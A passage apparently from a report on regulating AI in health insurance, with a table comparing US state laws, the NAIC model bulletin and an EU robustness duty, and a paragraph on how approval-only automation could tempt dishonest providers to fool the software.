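| State laws on AI in health coverage | In force in some states, with more from January 2027 | Not directly | Yes, mainly on medical necessity |
| NAIC model bulletin | Basis for guidance in at least 25 states | Indirectly, through testing and robustness | Yes |
| EU robustness duty | Starts December 2, 2027 | Yes, for life and health underwriting | Indirectly, through accuracy |

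The state laws may make manipulation slightly more attractive. If software can approve a request but only a person can deny it, the insurer saves the most staff time by automating approvals. This protects patients, but a dishonest provider then needs to fool only the software, because an approved request may never reach a person.
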